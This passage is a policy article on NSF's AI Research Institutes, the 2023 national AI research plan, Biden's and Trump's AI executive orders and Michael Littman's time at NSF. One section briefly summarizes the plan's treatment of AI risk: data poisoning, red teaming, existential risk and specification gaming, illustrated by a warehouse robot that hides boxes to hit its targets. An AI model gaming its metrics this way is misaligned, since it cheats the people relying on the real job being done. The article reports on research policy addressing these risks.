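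In their announcements of ARIA, NSF and Brown do not mention Littman or name the officials who approved the award. It is therefore unclear from the announcements whether he took part in the decision or formally recused himself.

### Did the research change as much as the wording?

NSF described the institutes differently in 2023 and 2025. In May 2023, it presented the new awards as part of a federal effort on the opportunities and risks of AI. It promised research on "ethical and trustworthy AI systems" and help in addressing potential harms, and the president's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, spoke of protecting people's safety and rights. The headline of its July 2025 announcement was about securing "American leadership in AI", and NSF tied the awards to the White House's AI Action Plan and its aim of "global AI dominance".

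The contrast is smaller than the headlines suggest. NSF's director also talked in 2023 about keeping the country at the forefront of a "global AI revolution", and in 2025 NSF still wanted ARIA's assistants to be "safer".

The research changed much less. Most of the 2023 institutes had practical subjects: cybersecurity, climate-friendly farming and forestry, disaster response and public health, and education (two institutes). Another linked AI to neuroscience, and only TRAILS was devoted entirely to trustworthy AI. In 2025 the three renewed institutes worked on the foundations of machine learning, classroom AI and the design of molecules. Of the two new ones, one worked on materials and the other, ARIA, on AI assistants. ARIA is concerned with safety at least as much as any 2023 institute except TRAILS.

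However, this comparison is weak evidence of the new administration's preferences. NSF had picked the themes for the two new institutes in August 2023, and the other three dated from 2020. The 2025 announcement used new language to describe research that was mostly already planned or under way.

The renewals are more likely to show change because they involve new plans. In 2020 Gibson described the classroom institute, led by the University of Colorado Boulder, as developing AI partners for group learning and AI systems that "promote equity". In 2025 NSF emphasized an "AI-ready workforce" and a semester-long course in AI literacy. The institute is still working on AI support for group learning, so its purpose changed more than its research did.

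AI-ALOE, an institute for adult learning, shifted its focus further. When NSF funded it in 2021, it aimed to make online education as good as classroom teaching and, ultimately, "more equitable". *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission* (Johnson, 2026) describes a second phase that helps workers adapt their skills as jobs change, and the institute's partners now include a bolt company and manufacturing groups. That is a substantive change, but AI had also changed a great deal in those five years, and an institute for adult learners would have had reason to think about jobs under any president.

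The most extreme change of wording followed the "superintelligence" order of September 2026. NSF renamed its AI page *Super Intelligence*, and there it now dates its investment in "super intelligence research" to the early 1960s. It has not renamed the National AI Research Institutes.

### One refusal, several renewals and no new competition

The clearest loss was AI2ES, the University of Oklahoma's institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography. It was in the first group of institutes in 2020 and had received about $20 million over five years. Its researchers studied how AI turns huge sets of weather data into predictions and how to tell the public how reliable those predictions are. NSF told the institute in August 2025 that it would not renew the grant, according to NBC News' *White House cuts to science funding threaten AI weather forecasting institute* (2025).

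Amy McGovern, the institute's director, said in FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* that the decision "destroys AI2ES". She argued that smaller grants to one or two researchers could not replace a collaboration among seven universities. Training programs were also at risk. The institute had supported about 50 students at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi alone, ten of them from a community college. Alan Gerard, a retired federal meteorologist, worried that government forecasters would rely more on private companies for AI.

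NSF did not give a reason. A spokesperson praised the early institutes and said further awards "remain possible, subject to appropriations". AI2ES got an extra year to spend the rest of its original grant.

NSF may have declined to renew the institute for political reasons, on the merits, or both. The institute had both "trustworthy" and "climate" in its name, the administration was trying to cut federal weather research, and NBC blamed White House cuts in its headline. Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), from a company that sells grant-writing software, describes renewal as a competition with outside reviewers and says the original awards never guaranteed it. FedScoop could not establish NSF's reasoning, and nobody outside the agency can determine it without the reviews.

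NSF funded five of the original seven institutes and has renewed all of them except AI2ES. It renewed three in July 2025 and the fourth, an MIT-led institute for AI and physics, in June 2026. The MIT-led institute's annual funding rose from $4 million to $4.98 million, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. The new amount comes to $24.9 million over five years.

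The first awards to the 2021 institutes are now ending. In October 2026, AI-ALOE received its $18.4 million, which will fund it through 2031. Johnson reports that its tools have reached more than 50,000 learners in over 500 courses, though these figures measure use rather than learning. Granted also reports a $20 million renewal for a Georgia Tech institute that works on optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option among many.

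TRAILS will need its own renewal to continue past 2028, and it could have a harder time than most getting one. NSF founded TRAILS partly to bring marginalized communities into AI development, and FedScoop reported that the administration has prohibited NSF from funding research related to diversity, equity and inclusion.

No new competition had opened by November 19, 2026, when NSF's program page still listed only the 2023 themes, whose deadlines passed in 2024. For now, a new subject can enter the network only if an existing institute takes it up. The MIT institute plans to do something like this in its second phase by using ideas from physics to understand and improve AI itself. On the program page, NSF still justifies the program by citing the 2023 national AI research plan, whose first aim was long-term investment in AI research.

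## The 2023 national AI research plan and the policy change of 2025

Littman helped write the national plan that NSF cites for its institutes. He told Baek that on his first day at NSF, colleagues told him he was now co-chair of the AI Research and Development Interagency Working Group, and that co-chairs were responsible for writing the plan.

Federal agencies use the working group to coordinate their AI research, and it also takes on tasks from more senior White House committees. Its members came from well beyond the science agencies. Littman was delighted to work with the Justice Department, the FBI and the Patent and Trademark Office, some of which he had known only from films.

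The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists Littman as one of 27 writers, although his story makes him sound like the main author. He shared the chair with Steven Lee of the Department of Energy and Craig Schlenoff of NIST, who were also on the writing team. Ten of the writers came from NIST, and others worked for NASA, the Department of Agriculture and the Missile Defense Agency. Littman was the only one from NSF. The list doesn't show who wrote which chapter, so nobody can safely attribute a particular passage to him.

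The team also had a lot of material to work from. In February 2022, five months before Littman arrived, the White House science office asked the public how to update the 2019 plan. It received more than 60 responses, most of which mentioned ethics or safety and security. Many respondents liked the plan's structure, so the writers kept it and reused text from the 2016 and 2019 plans. The White House published the updated plan in May 2023, ten months into Littman's term.

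### Nine strategies

The eight strategies kept from 2019 cover long-term investment in research, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and social effects, safety and security, shared data and computing, standards and benchmarks, the AI workforce, and partnerships with companies and universities. The ninth, added in 2023, covers international collaboration, including common standards, exchanges of expertise, and joint work in areas such as health care and environmental sustainability.

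The nine strategies have 47 subheadings between them. This is a weakness in a document meant to focus federal spending, because it is hard to think of an AI project that wouldn't fit under at least one of them.

The plan's chapter on ethics raised the possibility of review boards for AI research, modeled on those that review medical experiments. The boards could steer researchers away from questions that risked harm without any clear benefit. NSF could have required such a review for its AI grants, but the chapter only suggested exploring the idea.

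### Testing, alignment and long-term risk

The strategy on safety and security takes up about two of the plan's 38 pages. Its central question, which the plan leaves unanswered, is how much testing is enough before anyone uses a system that can behave differently from one run to the next or whose decisions nobody can fully explain.

The question is hard because a chatbot might answer the same medical question safely 99 times and dangerously the hundredth. By contrast, a successful test of a calculator program that adds two numbers shows that it will add them correctly tomorrow.

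The 2023 national AI research plan called for testing methods that could keep up with larger models, and for more use of formal verification. It also called for engineers to check each part of a complex system separately and then the whole, because safe parts can interact badly. It recommended giving more researchers access to large models, so that people outside the few organizations able to build them could look for faults.

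Unlike NSF's safe machine learning program, the plan covered deliberate attacks, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The plan recommended research on red teaming, in which trusted partners attack a system to find its weaknesses, and on protecting the few software tools that most AI developers rely on.

The 2023 plan covers long-term risk in one paragraph, which gives three examples. The first is "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", perhaps through AI that modifies itself. The second is that society might become so entangled with AI that it leads to large problems nobody can yet predict. The third is specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the job, much like the imagined warehouse robot that hides boxes. The plan describes these risks as hard to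 quantify and calls for more research, but doesn't specify what research.

The 2023 plan oddly listed specification gaming under long-term risks. Three months earlier, in its safe machine learning solicitation, NSF had treated much the same problem as one that developers of current systems had to prevent.

Alignment gets even less space. "Appropriate metrics for goal alignment" appears in a list of open questions about AI security, next to protection against attacks. Its place on the list implies that nobody had a good way to measure whether a system's goals matched its designers', but the safety chapter doesn't discuss the problem further.

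Another chapter of the plan encouraged research toward general-purpose AI. That term is looser than artificial general intelligence. A government can sensibly fund both more capable systems and research on their dangers, but neither chapter explains what agencies should do if capabilities get far ahead of safety, the situation that most worries people who take existential risk seriously.

The call for research on existential risk is consistent with Littman's view that such fears were overblown, since he never ruled the danger out. He may also have had no involvement in the paragraph.

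### What a research plan can do

The plan could not appropriate money or bind companies. The writers left regulation to other documents and confined themselves to research.

The plan is used mainly within government. An agency can cite it to justify a budget request or a new program, as NSF did with the institutes, and writing it gives officials from different agencies a reason to compare what they fund. The White House influences research priorities more directly through an annual memo, in which its budget and science offices tell agencies which research to prioritize. The memo for fiscal year 2024 included trustworthy AI among those priorities.

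NSF published its safe machine learning solicitation in February 2023, before the national plan came out, so the finished plan can't have prompted it. The plan was probably partly a description of what its writers' agencies already did.

### NSF's tasks under the 2023 executive order

President Biden gave NSF more specific instructions on October 30, 2023, in Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order's section on innovation (Federal Register, 2023) gave NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, three tasks, each with a deadline. Panchanathan said NSF "stands ready to fully implement" the order.

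The most urgent task was to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) within 90 days, by January 28, 2024. The 2023 plan had said the resource was needed because AI researchers were leaving universities for companies with better data and computers, and those who stayed without such access would "simply not be competitive". The pilot was to pool computing power, data, models and training from federal agencies and private companies, so that researchers at small colleges could use equipment their colleges couldn't afford.

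NSF launched the pilot in January 2024. Its announcement described four parts. One gave researchers access to shared resources through an online portal. Another, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, supported research on private or sensitive data. The other two covered making software work across different systems and teaching. By spring 2026, according to NSF, the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. Littman was enthusiastic about the resource, but it wasn't an IIS program, because the head of CISE's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure led the work.

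NSF also had 150 days to fund at least one Regional Innovation Engine that gave priority to AI. The Engines are regional partnerships meant to turn research into new businesses and jobs. NSF later said that seven of its first ten Engines had a significant focus on AI. After a year, the White House (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due by then on schedule, more than a hundred in all. The administration was assessing its own work shortly before an election, but the claim looks right for NSF's two early tasks.

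The remaining task in President Biden's order was to establish at least four new AI Institutes, on top of the existing 25, within 540 days, by April 22, 2025. NSF had created only two by then, both in astronomy. It announced two more, including ARIA, on July 29, about three months late and six months after President Trump had revoked the order. This brought the number of new institutes to four, the minimum Biden had asked for, though NSF credited Trump's AI Action Plan.

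Neither president had much influence on the institutes competition, since NSF had opened it and set its timetable before Biden's order. Panchanathan told reporters that the order had sped up NSF's work, according to MeriTalk. But for the institutes, at least, the order mostly made NSF's existing timetable a presidential deadline, which NSF missed.

### Two orders in three days

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). On January 23, he signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Baek merges the two orders when she writes that Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day by issuing "Removing Barriers".

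The January 20 order lists Biden's AI order among 78 items, which also cover climate policy, immigration and the Arctic coast, and gives no reason specific to AI. Trump justified the order in general terms, saying that the previous administration had filled the government with "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". He singled out diversity programs and the burden of climate regulation on business.

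*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gives Trump's reasons for changing AI policy. He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made it national policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

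The 2023 research plan came out five months before Biden's order, so it was not something agencies had done under that order, and neither of Trump's January orders names it. NAIRR also had a separate basis in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. The act directed NSF to fund AI research and to set up the task force that studied whether to build NAIRR, as the House Science Committee (2026) noted in a paper for a hearing on the AI Action Plan.

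### Littman's last months at NSF

Littman said the revocation meant that "a thing that we spent basically two years trying to follow up on" was "more or less taken off the table". Biden's order had been in force for less than 15 months, so Littman was either rounding up or including earlier work, such as the national plan.

NSF's own tasks under the order mostly survived, as the pilot and the institutes show. Littman's complaint makes more sense if he meant getting many agencies to follow a common policy. He described the effort as getting "all the pieces to come together", and revoking the order removed the policy that connected them.

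Littman told Baek in February 2025 that a federal hiring freeze had stopped the search for his successor just before interviews were due to begin. He expected AI to be one of the new administration's priorities, but he said colleagues who had dedicated their lives to supporting research felt "like they themselves are being targeted". The mass cancellation of NSF grants followed that spring, and the White House proposed cutting CISE's budget by almost two-thirds.

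Congress must pass a proposed budget cut before it becomes law. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) reviewed 20 years of NSF's budgets and concluded that the agency's standing in the executive branch had collapsed, while the congressional committees that write spending bills "never stopped defending it". Widder has advocated for NSF throughout his career, though he criticizes its supporters as well as its opponents.

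Panchanathan resigned in April 2025. In the newsletter that reported his departure, the head of CISE tried to reassure computer scientists that AI and quantum technology remained key priorities and that much of NSF's computing work fitted the views of the new White House science director.

Littman still had two projects he wanted to finish. His AI roadmap was meant to give newcomers to NSF an overview of what it funded in AI and what it planned next. He was also organizing what he called a "mini internal educational push" for staff who didn't work on AI, which he looked forward to because he missed teaching. It is unclear whether he completed either project. In its farewell message that summer, NSF praised his "visionary leadership" and his work on research, education and cooperation between agencies, but mentioned neither project. Both were for NSF's own staff, so he could have finished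 them without a public announcement.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the month Littman returned to Brown. The plan gave NSF a substantial role. It presented NAIRR as a way to support open models, which anyone can download and modify, and called such models "essential" for academic research, according to the science policy news service FYI. The plan recommended "lean and sustainable" operations for NAIRR, with more private partners. It also called for improving the market for large-scale computing power, which most academics could not afford.

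Brian Stone, the official performing the duties of NSF director, welcomed the plan for removing "barriers to American innovation". He promised new institutes, a partnership to build language models for science, the next phase of NAIRR, and testbeds for evaluating AI systems in realistic conditions. Most of that would have fitted under the 2023 plan, which also called for more testbeds and shared computing.

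The purpose had changed more than the list of projects. The 2023 plan began with the argument that the country "must first work to manage its risks" in order to benefit from AI. Stone talked about economic competitiveness and national security. Managing risk can serve those aims too, and a testbed is useful to anyone who needs to know whether a system works. But agencies no longer had a presidential order that made safe and trustworthy AI a goal in its own right.

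### IIS after Littman

Wendy Nilsen, Littman's deputy, became acting director of IIS that summer. The working group continued. Its co-chairs included Erion Plaku, an IIS program director who helped lead the institutes program. Plaku also became CISE's senior adviser for AI.

Nilsen's new post did not last long, because on December 15, 2025, NSF announced the reorganization that abolished its divisions. NSF said that having fewer layers would let it review proposals and award grants faster. In January it told computing researchers that their familiar programs would continue under new headings.

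The reorganization split up IIS's subjects, and no single official now has the job Littman had. In 2026, the directorate's website listed machine learning and data under Computing and AI Foundations, and research on people and computing under Human-Centered Computing and Education. A separate section covers intelligent technologies that must operate safely in physical, digital and human environments.

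A professor on loan would also find it harder to get a comparable post. Zhang reported in May 2026 that NSF no longer had rotators supervising federal employees and had planned to cut the number of rotators from nearly 400 to about 70. By then, Irina Dolinskaya, a career official, headed CISE. Ellen Zegura, who had been running the directorate, had moved to the NSF director's office to take responsibility for AI across the agency.

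The White House fired every member of NSF's governing board in April 2026. Trump had nominated Jim O'Neill as director on March 2, according to AERA's *NSF Updates* (2026), but Stone was still performing the director's duties in September.

The 2023 research plan is no longer the White House's main statement on AI research, though its formal status is unclear. NSF takes its current priorities from the AI Action Plan and two documents from July 2026: a White House report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, and the memo on research priorities for fiscal year 2028. The memo calls for investment in "AI for science as a national mission", meaning the use of AI to make discoveries in other fields.

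To support that aim, NSF has already announced a $100 million program for up to ten regional computing hubs. States, universities, companies and philanthropies will supply the computers, and NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff and training. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) likewise listed "harnessing AI to accelerate discovery" among the agency's main aims. Research on AI itself continues, including the projects planned under AI Forge.
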